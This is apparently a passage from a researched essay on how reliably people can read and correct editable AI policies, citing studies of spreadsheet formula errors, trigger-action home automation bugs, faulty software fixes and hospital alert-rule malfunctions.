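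Computer time grows much more slowly than a tree's size, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. In a balanced tree with 32 leaves, that path has five tests. With 1,646 leaves, as many as the tree that controlled the building in Tucson, a balanced tree needs only about eleven, so the computer does about twice the work for a tree fifty times larger. Computer time is therefore a fair measure of how hard it is to trace one decision, but a poor measure of how hard it is to find the branch that will cause trouble.

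Memory does grow with the whole tree, but neither measure reflects what the tests mean. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) includes two paths that show the problem. In LunarLander, the tree fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.05, its rotation is at most 0.02 and it is falling faster than 0.1. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the tree chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08.

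Both paths have three tests, so a computer would follow them at about the same speed. An engineer could ask whether the 0.1 in the first path is too cautious, but nobody can say whether the second path is sensible, because its features are numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen. A language model's explanation of the Ms. Pac-Man path mostly repeated which features were above or below their thresholds. Ringer and Tokic accept that a large tree with clear measurements might be easier to read than a small one without them, and call for user studies.

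### Are trees and programs easier to read than temporal logic?

A defender of editable policies could reply that temporal logic is an unfair test. A tree or program chooses one action in each situation, so the reader doesn't have to imagine every path a planner might take. The reader can also run the tree or program, and programmers read code for a living. The tree format in Siu and colleagues' experiment only rearranged the conditions of a temporal rule, so it doesn't settle the matter. Kohler and colleagues cite several user studies behind the common belief that people understand trees better than neural networks, but they also cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network.

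This reply is plausible, but the recent evidence for it is thin. Qian and colleagues tested simulatability directly by giving 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asking them to infer its action in four situations. The paper charts the answers to each question but doesn't state an overall accuracy. The questions are also puzzling because they list values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the printed tree begins by testing feature 13. Qian and colleagues also cut their printed trees to three levels, but the agent runs the full trees, so a reader could follow the printed version perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

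Predicting single actions is also a weak guide to how a whole game will go. In one LunarLander comparison, Qian and colleagues' tree chose the same action as the original network in 78% of situations but earned only 46% of the network's reward. Another readable model matched the network in 73% of situations and earned almost twice the network's reward. A few disagreements at the wrong moment can crash the lander, and a reader who checks one decision at a time may not see which disagreements matter.

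The Pong shortcut shows that researchers can find an unknown fault by reading a tree. A more informative test would give the unedited Pong program to people who have never heard of the shortcut and ask them when it will lose. They could trace the line that compares the enemy's height with 0.25 in a few seconds, but to answer the question they would have to imagine an enemy that stops following the ball.

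## How often do people make mistakes in formulas and code?

An overseer who finds a faulty rule still has to write a better one. The best evidence on how often people get small pieces of logic wrong comes from spreadsheets. Someone writes a formula once, and it produces a new answer every time its inputs change, usually with nobody checking.

Many formulas have the same form as a policy's rules. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), a review of 122 papers, gives the example of a company that pays 5% commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3% on anything less. If the formula's writer types ">" instead of ">=", a salesperson who sells exactly $1,500 gets $45 instead of $75. Everybody else gets the right amount, so the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

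### Error rates per formula and per line

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected studies of spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could count every mistake. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong.

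In the compilation *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), Panko found at least one mistake in 51% of laboratory spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. Error rates depended heavily on the task. In a task that researchers had designed to be simple, people got about 2% of cells wrong. In another experiment, which counted only the formulas that linked one worksheet to another, 17% were wrong.

Professional programmers make mistakes about as often. Panko draws on four large collections of industrial code inspections, in which colleagues read programs line by line and found 1.9 to 3.7 errors per hundred lines. Inspectors miss some faults, so the true rates were probably higher.

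Panko thinks the two sets of figures are similar because both reflect the limits of human attention. People make mistakes in roughly 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial mental tasks, including writing and arithmetic. If Panko is right, people who write rules for an AI system should make mistakes at a similar rate, although these studies didn't test that.

Experience helps less than one might expect. One experiment found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates, business students who had rarely built spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of practice. The experienced group got 1.1% of cells wrong, half the undergraduates' rate, but it had only 17 members. Panko notes that studies of other tasks often find a similar two-to-one ratio.

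People are also bad at judging whether they have made a mistake. In another experiment, the typical participant estimated a 10% chance of having made one, but 86% of participants had. An overseer's confidence in an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit is correct.

### How small rates add up

A policy is free of mistakes only if every rule in it is right. If each of n rules has a probability p of being wrong, and mistakes are independent of each other, all n rules are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

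P(at least one mistake) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 2% per rule, a person who writes a 30-rule policy has a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of getting at least one rule wrong. For a three-line edit, the chance is about 6% (1 − 0.98³).

| Lines written | 1% error rate | 2% error rate | 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% | 71% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 98% |

Most people underestimate how quickly the chance of an error grows with the number of formulas. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, says that when 5% of formulas are wrong, many people put the chance of a mistake somewhere in the spreadsheet at 15% or 20%. With only ten formulas, the chance is already 40%.

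The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because mistakes tend to cluster. Someone who misunderstands the task may get five formulas wrong, while someone else gets none wrong. At Panko's average error rate of 3.9%, about 75% of 35-cell spreadsheets would contain a mistake if mistakes were independent, but experimenters found mistakes in 51%. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from partly different experiments. If mistakes cluster, the chance of at least one is between 2% and 6% for a three-line edit, and between 2% and 45% for 30 rules.

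The 30-rule figure applies to a policy that a person writes from scratch. An overseer who corrects a tree produced by an algorithm writes only the edited lines, so the three-line figure is more relevant in that case. The algorithm's rules may also be wrong, but we can't estimate how often from spreadsheet research.

### What reviewers catch

One remedy is to have someone else check the work. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 undergraduates to find them, first alone and then in groups of three. Panko tried to keep them from rushing. Students found 63% of the errors when working alone and 83% in groups.

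The groups did better only because they pooled what their members had already found. No group discovered an error that all three members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone. If people missed errors independently, three combined lists would cover 1 − 0.37³ = 95% of them. The actual figure was 83% because some errors were hard for everyone. A second or third reviewer therefore helps, but less than the first reviewer's score would suggest.

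If reviewers check the 30-rule policy and correct every mistake they find, the chance that any remain falls from 45% to 20% with one reviewer who catches 63% of mistakes, and to 10% with a group that catches 83%. For the three-line edit, the chance falls from 6% to about 2% with one reviewer and 1% with the group. This assumes that every correction is right, which is doubtful.

Reviewers of code may also do worse than Panko's students. Panko's 2016 paper reports that a single person inspecting software detects 20% to 40% of errors. In one of the experiments used for that range, people working alone found 23% of the planted errors and teams of three found 44%. A reviewer who catches 23% would lower the risk for the 30-rule policy only from 45% to 37%.

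Averages like these also hide large differences between kinds of mistakes. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko estimates that people catch 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, but only 40% to 60% of formulas with faulty logic, and almost no mistakes in the overall model, such as leaving out something important. Panko calls these numbers rough, but they are consistent with the thermostat example. A reviewer who compared the edited line with what the overseer meant it to do would approve it, because nothing in the line would make them think of the night guard.

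### How bad are the spreadsheets that companies use?

Panko's 2016 compilation includes 85 spreadsheets from real organizations, and auditors who spent days on each one found errors in 94% of them. Errors were this common even though companies might check their own spreadsheets more carefully than people check small laboratory spreadsheets that nobody depends on, and might discover mistakes through use. Other researchers often repeat the 94% figure. Poon and colleagues, for example, take it from earlier papers and didn't measure it again.

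Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, examined an earlier version of the compilation, which gave the same 94% and an average cell error rate of 5.2%. They consider neither figure reliable. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most didn't explain what they counted as an error. The rates also varied widely. One source found errors in 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7% of cells in three workbooks from the same company.

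More seriously, 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the 5.2% figure come from a single study that counted "issues" raised by auditors, not errors. The auditors were reviewing the first versions of financial models, which the developers then revised six times on average. Without that study, the average cell error rate falls from 5.2% to about 1.3%, but the share of spreadsheets with an error falls only from 94% to 91%.

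Many suspicious formulas turn out not to be errors. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) audited 25 spreadsheets from five organizations and discussed each suspicious formula with the person who built the spreadsheet. Of the 381 issues they raised, 117 were errors. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors.

The choice of spreadsheets probably explains part of the difference between finding nine clean spreadsheets out of 25 and finding almost none. A company is unlikely to pay for days of auditing unless a spreadsheet is large, important or suspect. Powell and colleagues, by contrast, asked volunteers to provide spreadsheets they understood well. The thoroughness of an audit matters too. In an earlier study of 50 spreadsheets, Powell's team found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus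 Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that the inspectors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and may have missed errors.

Even after these corrections, an error rate of 1% to 2% per formula is plausible for spreadsheets in use. That is lower than the laboratory average, but high enough that most large spreadsheets would contain a mistake unless the mistakes cluster strongly.

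Errors were clustered in the study of 25 spreadsheets. Two spreadsheets from the same organization had 22 and 44 errors, more than half of the total. All five from a small consulting firm had no errors. The researchers saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. A schedule for assigning nurses and doctors to shifts was nearly perfect, while a financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions of dollars in taxes were hard to understand and prone to error.

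### Most mistakes do little harm

Powell and colleagues also corrected each of the 117 errors and recorded how much the results changed. In 47 cases, the results stayed the same. Of the 66 errors whose effect they could express as a percentage, 47 changed a result by less than 10%, and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest error in dollar terms was over $100 million. If an edit has a 6% chance of containing a mistake, its chance of causing serious harm is therefore lower than 6%. Since a few errors cause most of the damage, an overseer needs to know which rules could cause it.

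But an error that does no harm today may do some later. Many of the 47 errors with no effect were formulas that referred to a wrong cell that happened to contain the same number as the right one. The Pong program's reliance on the enemy paddle was a very similar fault. When an AI system moves to a new building, hospital or game, inputs that used to match may differ.

A mistake can also disable a safeguard without stopping the rest of the program. AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm, used a quantitative model to manage its clients' money. According to the SEC (2011), the US securities regulator, an error in the model's code disabled one of its main components for controlling risk. The error entered the model in April 2007, and a senior manager learned of it in June 2009 (InvestmentNews, *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model*). Clients had raised concerns about poor performance,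 but the firm blamed other factors.

Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, then told colleagues to keep quiet about the error and not to fix it immediately. Clients didn't hear about it until April 2010. The SEC put their losses at $217 million, which the firm agreed to repay. Some of those losses resulted from the concealment, so we can't attribute all of them to the coding error. But more than two years passed before the manager learned of the error, even though the people who maintained the program could read it. Poor returns have many possible causes, so they didn't show which line of code was wrong.

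### Editing and running an AI policy

Most of these studies measured people writing something new. An editor writes fewer lines, but has to fit them into logic that another person or an algorithm produced. One experiment in Powell and colleagues' review is closer to editing. Students built a spreadsheet and then changed some of its parameters to see what would happen. They corrected 39% of their mechanical errors, such as typing mistakes, and 30% of their errors of logic and omission, but they added new errors of each kind and the total rose. Small changes can therefore increase the number of errors even in work that people have just finished, and 6% may be too low an estimate for edits to an unfamiliar policy.

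On the other hand, AI policies are often easier to test than spreadsheets. Testing a program by running it requires some way to tell whether the output is right. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, considers the lack of such a check the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets, because usually nobody has calculated the answer in any other way. An engineer who runs a LunarLander policy in a simulator can tell that something is wrong if the craft crashes, even without knowing the correct engine setting at every moment.

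Panko cites evidence that repeated testing reduces errors in commercial software from between 2% and 5% of lines to between 0.1% and 0.3%. At a 0.2% error rate, a 30-rule policy has about a 6% chance of containing a mistake, the same as an untested three-line edit at 2%. Programmers spend a quarter to 40% of their development time on this testing. A simulator can run thousands of episodes with little effort, so testing a policy might take less of an engineer's time, though somebody still has to build the simulator and decide what counts as a failure.

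Simulation reveals a mistake only if it includes a situation that triggers the mistake and the engineer measures the harm. A simulated office with staff from eight to six would show that the edited thermostat keeps everyone warm. Panko warns that people tend to choose test cases their program will pass, and that they need training to look for cases that might break it. An overseer who forgot about the guard when editing the thermostat could easily leave the guard out of the simulation too.

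## What goes wrong when non-programmers write rules?

The person who knows that a guard works weekend nights is more likely to be the building's manager than a programmer. End-user programming lets people like this manager write rules for themselves. Researchers have studied it closely in homes, where people automate lights, locks and heating with products such as Home Assistant and IFTTT. These products use trigger-action rules, such as:

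*If the front door opens while the time is after 10 pm, then turn on the hall light.*

This trigger-action rule looks much like a line of the thermostat program. But the thermostat program runs repeatedly and returns one action each time, while a trigger-action rule does nothing until its trigger occurs and acts independently of the other rules in the house.

Most home automations are simple. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which over 300 people wrote 1,590 automations. Of these, 78% needed only one trigger and one action. Another 17% needed several triggers, and people make more mistakes when writing this kind.

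### Confusing events with states

The hall light rule combines an event, which happens at one moment (the door opens), with a state, which lasts for a while (it is after 10 pm). Everyday English doesn't clearly distinguish the two. "If it's raining, close the window" could mean that the window should close when the rain starts or stay closed as long as the rain lasts.

In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) report two user studies of how people interpret and write trigger-action rules. Participants interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a desired behavior. The paper also distinguishes between kinds of action. Sending a message is over at once, brewing coffee takes time and then finishes, and a light stays on until something turns it off. Someone who writes "if the door is open, turn on the light"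 may expect the light to go off when the door closes, but no rule turns it off.

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, by Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), describes ten classes of bugs involving timing, control flow and mistaken expectations. The researchers showed 153 people a series of rules, half of them buggy, and asked what each rule would do. For most of the ten classes, people had more trouble predicting what a rule would do when it contained the bug, so overseers may often find the rules that need correcting harder to understand.

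One of their examples is a rule that orders a pizza if its author comes within a mile of a pizza shop. The rule's author means the event of arriving in the neighborhood. But if the system treats being within a mile as a state and checks it once a minute, it will order about twenty pizzas during a twenty-minute walk past the shop.

Zancanaro and colleagues tested whether better wording would help people notice bugs like this. Thirty psychology students who had never programmed read a tutorial and then six scenarios, two of which had buggy rules. For each scenario, they chose one of four descriptions of what would happen. Half of the rules used "if" for everything, while the others used "when" for events and "while" for states. For half of the students, the tutorial explained that the system checks its rules repeatedly. The table shows how many students answered correctly when the rules were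 buggy.

| Tutorial | Rules with "if" | Rules with "when" and "while" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Explains repeated checking | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Random guessing would give about 4 out of 15, so students with the least help did worse than chance. Across all the scenarios, "when" and "while" raised accuracy from 64% to 79%. The groups were small. The researchers had printed events and states in different colors, so the students' mistakes probably didn't come from confusing the two. Average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 in every condition, so the students who did badly had little idea that they had.

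Designers could stop using the word "if." In a doctoral thesis based on studies in Italian, Andrao found that non-programmers naturally prefer "if" and "when," although both are ambiguous. "As soon as" worked better for events, and "while" or "as long as" worked better for states.

### Repairing a rule that opens the blinds at night

An overseer usually starts with a policy that mostly works and a complaint about it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, recreated this situation in a simulated 3-D house. Thirty people went through a routine in which a device behaved incorrectly, then tried to fix the rules. Ten of them had only a page for editing rules.

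In one task, a rule meant to keep a room bright also opened the blind at night:

*IF brightness falls below level 1, THEN open the blind.*

Some participants left this rule alone and added another:

*IF the clock turns 10 pm, THEN close the blind.*

The participants assumed that the new rule would keep the blind closed, but it only closes the blind once, at 10 pm. When the resident switches off the bedside lamp at 11 pm, brightness falls below level 1 and the original rule opens the blind. The blind then stays open all night because the new rule won't run again until the next evening. The right repair adds a condition to the original rule so that it doesn't run when it is dark outside. Only one of the ten unaided participants found this repair.

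Results were similar elsewhere. On four of the five tasks, at most two of the ten unaided participants wrote a fully correct repair. Half succeeded on the fifth, where a light came on too late in winter and people could fix it by changing 6:20 pm to 4:00 pm. In 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, people misunderstood what IF, WHILE or THEN meant, and none of those sessions ended with a fully correct repair. One common mistake was to add "WHILE the clock is 10 pm" to a rule to make it run at ten as well, which instead stopped it from running at almost any other time.

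Participants with programming experience scored somewhat higher, but that experience could also mislead them. Seven people gave up on a garage door task because they were determined to use a loop, which trigger-action rules don't have, and six of the seven had programming experience. A single rule that closes the door when the sensor stops detecting anything would have worked.

Zhang and colleagues also built two tools that suggest repairs. With one, a person marks on a timeline when a device did the wrong thing, and the software searches for rule changes that would have prevented it. People using this tool did significantly better on three of the five tasks, though they took 11 minutes on average instead of 5. Participants still had to choose among the suggestions. In the window blind task, both tools suggested the right repair, but only 50% to 60% of participants picked it.

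The other tool looks for moments when residents undid an automatic action or operated a device by hand. It was quicker to use but gave no significant benefit when a garage door or gate stayed open with nobody there to see it. People can't override a fault they haven't noticed, so it won't appear in a record of their overrides.

### Rules that are correct alone and wrong together

Suppose one member of a household writes "if it starts raining, close the window," and another writes "if the room gets warmer than 26 degrees, open the window." Each rule does what the person who wrote it intended. On a warm afternoon, it starts to rain and the window closes. The closed room then warms past 26 degrees, so the window opens and the rain comes in.

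Checking each rule separately does not reveal conflicts between rules, and a house with 20 rules has 190 pairs to check. Some rules can also trigger each other in an endless loop. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) presents a tool that flags possible conflicts and lets people step through them. An exploratory study with 15 users suggested that the tool helps, but users still have to decide which rule should take priority.

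Decision trees and ordered rule lists avoid direct contradictions because they return only one action at a time. However, one rule can still block another, as when the line added in Seaquest blocked the rules for shooting.

The window also has a problem unrelated to the temperature rule. If somebody opens it by hand during a shower, nothing closes it, because the rain has already started. The rain rule needs a second trigger, for when the window opens. In 2016, Nandi and Ernst used an automatic analysis to check for missing triggers in 96 rules that people had written for openHAB, a home automation platform. They found that 80% of the rules had fewer triggers than they needed. A missing trigger matters only when the event it should have caught occurs, so some of these rules may never have caused trouble.

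### Stating the goal instead of the rules

People could avoid much of this work by stating what must always be true and letting software write the rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) built *AutoTap* to do this. They first asked 71 owners of smart devices what they wanted from their homes, and nearly all the answers fitted seven templates. A user fills in a template from menus, for example to say that the window should never be open while it is raining.

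AutoTap translates this sentence into temporal logic, the kind of formal language that people in the capture-the-flag experiment found so hard to judge, but the user never has to read the formula. The software then models the states that the devices can be in, together with the events that move them from one state to another, and looks for every step that leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one. The window example has two such steps, and AutoTap writes a rule for each:

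- If rain starts while the window is open, close it.
- If the window opens during rain, close it again.

If an existing rule causes the problem, AutoTap can narrow that rule instead. It also preserves any behavior that already satisfied the user's requirement, so the window can still open on dry days.

In a second study, 78 people each tried to express seven goals from a set of 14. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either ordinary rules or AutoTap's templates. For each of the 14 goals, more people succeeded with the templates, and the difference was significant for five. The templates helped most when a goal needed several rules. One such goal was to stop a robot vacuum from getting tangled in a curtain's drawstring, which lies on the floor when the curtain is open. This takes two rules, one for when the vacuum starts and one for when the curtain opens. Fewer than 5% of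 the people writing rules included both, while over 55% of those using templates got it right.

The templates also led to a new kind of mistake. Some people chose "should always occur together" for the open curtain and the running vacuum, so opening the curtain would start the vacuum. On a goal that needed either two templates or six rules, everyone missed something. Zhang and colleagues warn that they based the goals on requirements people had expressed in the first study, which probably favored the templates.

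The software itself was reliable. It produced working rules for 157 of the 158 correct sets of requirements that participants wrote, and repaired 23 of 25 programs that the researchers had deliberately broken. In a test on home automation apps with 1,177 rules, a later system, *TAPFixer* (2024), repaired 87% of the faults caused by interacting rules.

But these guarantees cover only what somebody asked for. In the warm house, AutoTap could keep the carpet dry by stopping the temperature rule from opening the window during rain. If the room passes 26 degrees while it's raining and stays above it, the room stays hot after the rain stops, because the temperature doesn't cross 26 again and so nothing opens the window.

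### Showing people what they haven't tested

Spreadsheet users rarely test their formulas systematically. Earlier studies cited in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found that users are far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Seeing the spreadsheet produce numbers makes them more confident, even with no sign that the numbers are correct.

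Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and colleagues developed a method called What You See Is What You Test to counter this. The spreadsheet draws a red border around each cell with an untested formula. Users tick values they believe are right, and the software works out which formulas, and which branches within them, produced those values. As the ticks cover more of the connections between cells, the borders change from red through purple to blue. Editing a formula turns its cell's border red again, along with the borders of cells that depend on it.

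In the team's experiments, tests that covered these connections caught more faults than randomly generated tests. People who used the colored borders tested more thoroughly and were less overconfident, without any training in the theory behind the borders.

The same display could remind an overseer to retest everything downstream of an edit. But it relies on the user's ticks, so a faulty cell turns blue if the user accepts a wrong value. Full coverage can also miss an important combination of inputs. Someone could test every branch of the edited thermostat by trying it in the morning, on a hot afternoon and in an empty building at night, but never try it in an occupied building at night.

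### Do language models reduce these errors?

People can now ask language models about faulty automations, which older tools did little to fix. *Empirical evaluation of LLMs in predicting fixes of Configuration bugs* (2025) draws on 190 discussions from a Home Assistant forum, 129 of which concerned debugging. That share is unsurprising because a help forum attracts people with bugs, but existing tools could detect at most 14 of the 129 problems and fix none.

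Models make some mistakes that people seldom would. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a model was asked for a rule to turn on the stair and corridor lights at half brightness when somebody was present. It looked through the available sensors but never created the rule. In another case, it chose the right command for a water heater but left out required settings. *Trail* (2026) describes a small model that tried to turn on a bedroom air conditioner in a home that didn't have one. Software can catch many such errors by comparing the model's output with a list of devices and their settings.

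Rules that are well formed but wrong are a harder problem. *SmartHomeSecure* (2026) uses a language model to repair home automations, and reports that the model does better when the prompt states the constraints a repair must satisfy. But its evaluation left out timing faults and interference between automations. The system also checks a repair's syntax and structure without running it, and a check like that would accept the rule that closes the blind at 10 pm.

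These papers test models rather than the people using them, so they don't show whether people make fewer mistakes with a model's help. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) argues that AI may reduce typing errors in spreadsheets while creating systematic errors that recur wherever someone reuses a formula. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its prediction fits the kinds of mistakes that models make in smart homes. Andrao adds that people use more varied and ambiguous language when they can word a rule freely, so a model may have to guess whether "if" refers to an event or a state.

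People don't seem to check a model's work much more carefully than their own. Participants in the *TableTalk* (2025) study did very little testing or debugging when they built spreadsheets with either of two AI tools, and evaluators later found formula errors in the output of both. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (Thorne and Sarkar, 2025) proposes that users write tests before the model writes any formulas. Users would then have to decide what the right answer is before seeing a plausible one from the model, but the proposal has no experimental results yet.

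## How often does a correction introduce a new fault?

Editing a policy that mostly works can break behavior that was right, a risk that writing a new policy doesn't carry. The best record of how often this happens comes from software maintenance. Programmers record every change to a large program, and researchers can often trace a fault to the change that caused it.

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in four operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years. Across the four systems, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The true rates are probably higher, because the count excludes faulty fixes that hadn't yet affected anyone.

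These incorrect fixes include failed or incomplete repairs as well as regressions. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the research, reports that almost half of the mistakes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, but this doesn't show how many were new faults. The post also quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software quality, that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. The figure has passed 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

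The hardest faults to fix were concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of the fixes for these bugs were incorrect. *VeriFix* (2025) cites studies in which nearly 70% of concurrency fixes were faulty at the first attempt. It attributes this to developers usually testing only the inputs that exposed the original bug, although the result also depends on the order in which the parts run. A policy that chooses one action at a time avoids most bugs of this kind, but an overseer can still test an edit too narrowly, for example by trying the edited thermostat only on a cold Monday morning.

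Reviewers catch many bad fixes before release. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) covers 1,099 bugs in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) whose fixes went through more than one version. Correctness problems led to revisions for 25.4% of these bugs, and incomplete fixes led to revisions for 16.5%. The most common reason, at 27.4%, was a problem with the message describing the change. An overseer who edits a policy alone has no reviewer to catch a bad fix.

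### How risky is a one-line edit?

The edits to Pong, Seaquest and the thermostat each changed a single line, while a fix to an operating system can change dozens. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry measured how the risk of a new fault grows with the size of a change. They extracted 72,258 file changes from the history of one part of the software for 5ESS, a Lucent Technologies telephone switching system. That part had nearly two million lines of code.

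Purushothaman and Perry counted a change as an error if a later bug fix altered the same lines. By this measure, less than 4% of one-line changes were wrong. The rate was about 2% for inserting a new line and nearly 5% for modifying an existing one, and it reached about 50% for changes of more than 500 lines. They were testing an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong, and they think the project's routine code inspections may explain why its rate was so much lower.

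Purushothaman and Perry's method misses some errors. If a change broke something elsewhere in the program and a programmer repaired it there, they counted the original change as correct. They also found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused errors, but their method would miss such errors because a deleted line leaves nothing for a later fix to alter. For example, if someone deleted the thermostat's frost protection and the pipes burst, the deletion would still count as correct.

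They also state that nearly 40% of bug fixes introduced further bugs, which is hard to reconcile with the low error rates for small changes. The figure appears to mean that when someone later changed the lines of a bug fix, about 40% of those changes were themselves bug fixes. That would leave out fixes nobody changed again, so 40% is too high an estimate of how often a correction goes wrong.

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also reports a high rate. The researchers read the replies to 100 fixes for neural-network code on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found that 29 of the fixes introduced new bugs. This rate may not apply elsewhere, because advice on a public forum gets less checking than a change to a company's product. Only about two of the 29 new bugs were of the same type as the bug they replaced, so a test for the old bug would be unlikely to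 reveal the new one.

### When one repair causes the next fault

A repair that introduces a fault creates the need for another repair, which carries its own risk. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, call such a sequence a regression bug chain. They trace one through the code for Intel graphics hardware, which uses a table to manage access to the computer's memory:

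1. A programmer changed how Linux sets up the table, to deal with failures in the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. Linux then crashed when it tried to use table entries that didn't exist.
2. The repair restricted the table to a valid range on two chipsets, the i915 and i945. But the new code failed to detect the table's size on another chipset, the i830.
3. The next repair corrected the size detection on the i830 and introduced a third regression.
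4. A final repair changed how Linux works out the total number of entries.

The sequence took 290 days from the first bug report. Daniel Vetter, the main developer of the graphics driver, wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix."

Xiao and colleagues studied 1,579 regressions in Linux. Of the 1,542 code changes that fixed a regression, they found 60 (3.9%) that also introduced one. The true rate is probably higher, because they could identify both the change that caused a regression and the change that fixed it for fewer than three-quarters of the regressions. Their rate is still fairly close to Jones's 7%. Both are well below the rates that Yin and colleagues found, which also include fixes that didn't work.

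At these rates, most corrections are worth making. If a correction has an 80% chance of removing the original fault and a 7% chance of adding a new one, it reduces harm on average unless the new fault is more than about 11 times as harmful as the old one.

The 60 faulty repairs produced 100 chains, many of which overlap. One group of 14 linked bugs accounts for 24 of them. Bugs in chains took 2.4 times as long to fix, on average, as isolated regressions. This may be partly because difficult bugs are more likely to be repaired badly, since in 71% of the chains the first bug was the hardest to fix. Most of the bugs involved code for particular hardware, which programmers can't test on every machine. In 13 of the chains, the last fault was found at least four major versions after the first.

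Linux developers now fix regressions faster. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (Ruohonen and Alami, 2024) found that fixes took less than a month on average between 2021 and 2024, though hardware drivers were still the most prone to regressions. Linux has a huge number of users who complain when an update breaks their graphics, while an editable policy in one building or hospital has far fewer people watching it.

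### Hospital alerts that stopped unnoticed

Hospitals have used something close to an editable policy for decades. A clinical decision support system compares each patient's record with a set of rules and suggests a test or a drug when the record meets a rule's conditions. Doctors make the final decision, but if a rule stops working, a patient may miss a test.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It used each alert's history before and after the malfunction to estimate how many alerts doctors should have seen.

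| Alert | What changed | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code number | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missed |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two conditions added to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed |
| All reminders | A cleanup of the surrounding software | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | An outside drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

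The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so far fewer patients were involved. Wright and colleagues didn't measure whether any of them was harmed.

Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but often disturbs the thyroid. In simplified form, the rule was:

```
if drug == 40 and years_on_drug >= 1 and years_since_thyroid_test >= 1:
    suggest("thyroid test")
```

In November 2009, amiodarone's code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert rule. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients wouldn't have triggered an alert for a year anyway. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and happened to notice that the alert didn't appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the fault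 the next day.

Nobody had edited this rule. A reader who didn't know about the new code would have found nothing wrong with it, because the text was still what its author had intended.

The lead alert failed because of an edit. Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for children, and the hospital had a separate alert for each age. Somebody added conditions on gender and smoking status to the rule for two-year-olds but didn't specify which values should match, so both conditions were always false and the alert stopped. Wright and colleagues suspect that the person meant to edit a different rule. If so, any testing would have focused on that other rule. The hospital had no process for checking that the remaining rules still worked. The lead alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working, which may have made the gap harder to notice.

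The researchers discovered this fault only after it had ended, when they graphed the history of all 201 active alerts. The hospital's change log contained no edits to the rule since 2006. An automatic log had recorded some changes, but because of a software problem the team could not put them in order and had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained. Somebody had eventually removed the two conditions, also without documenting the change.

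Users noticed extra alerts much sooner. After the software cleanup, which the hospital had considered low-risk, the system suggested mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users complained immediately. Users also reported the antiplatelet fault almost at once, although the staff took weeks to find its cause.

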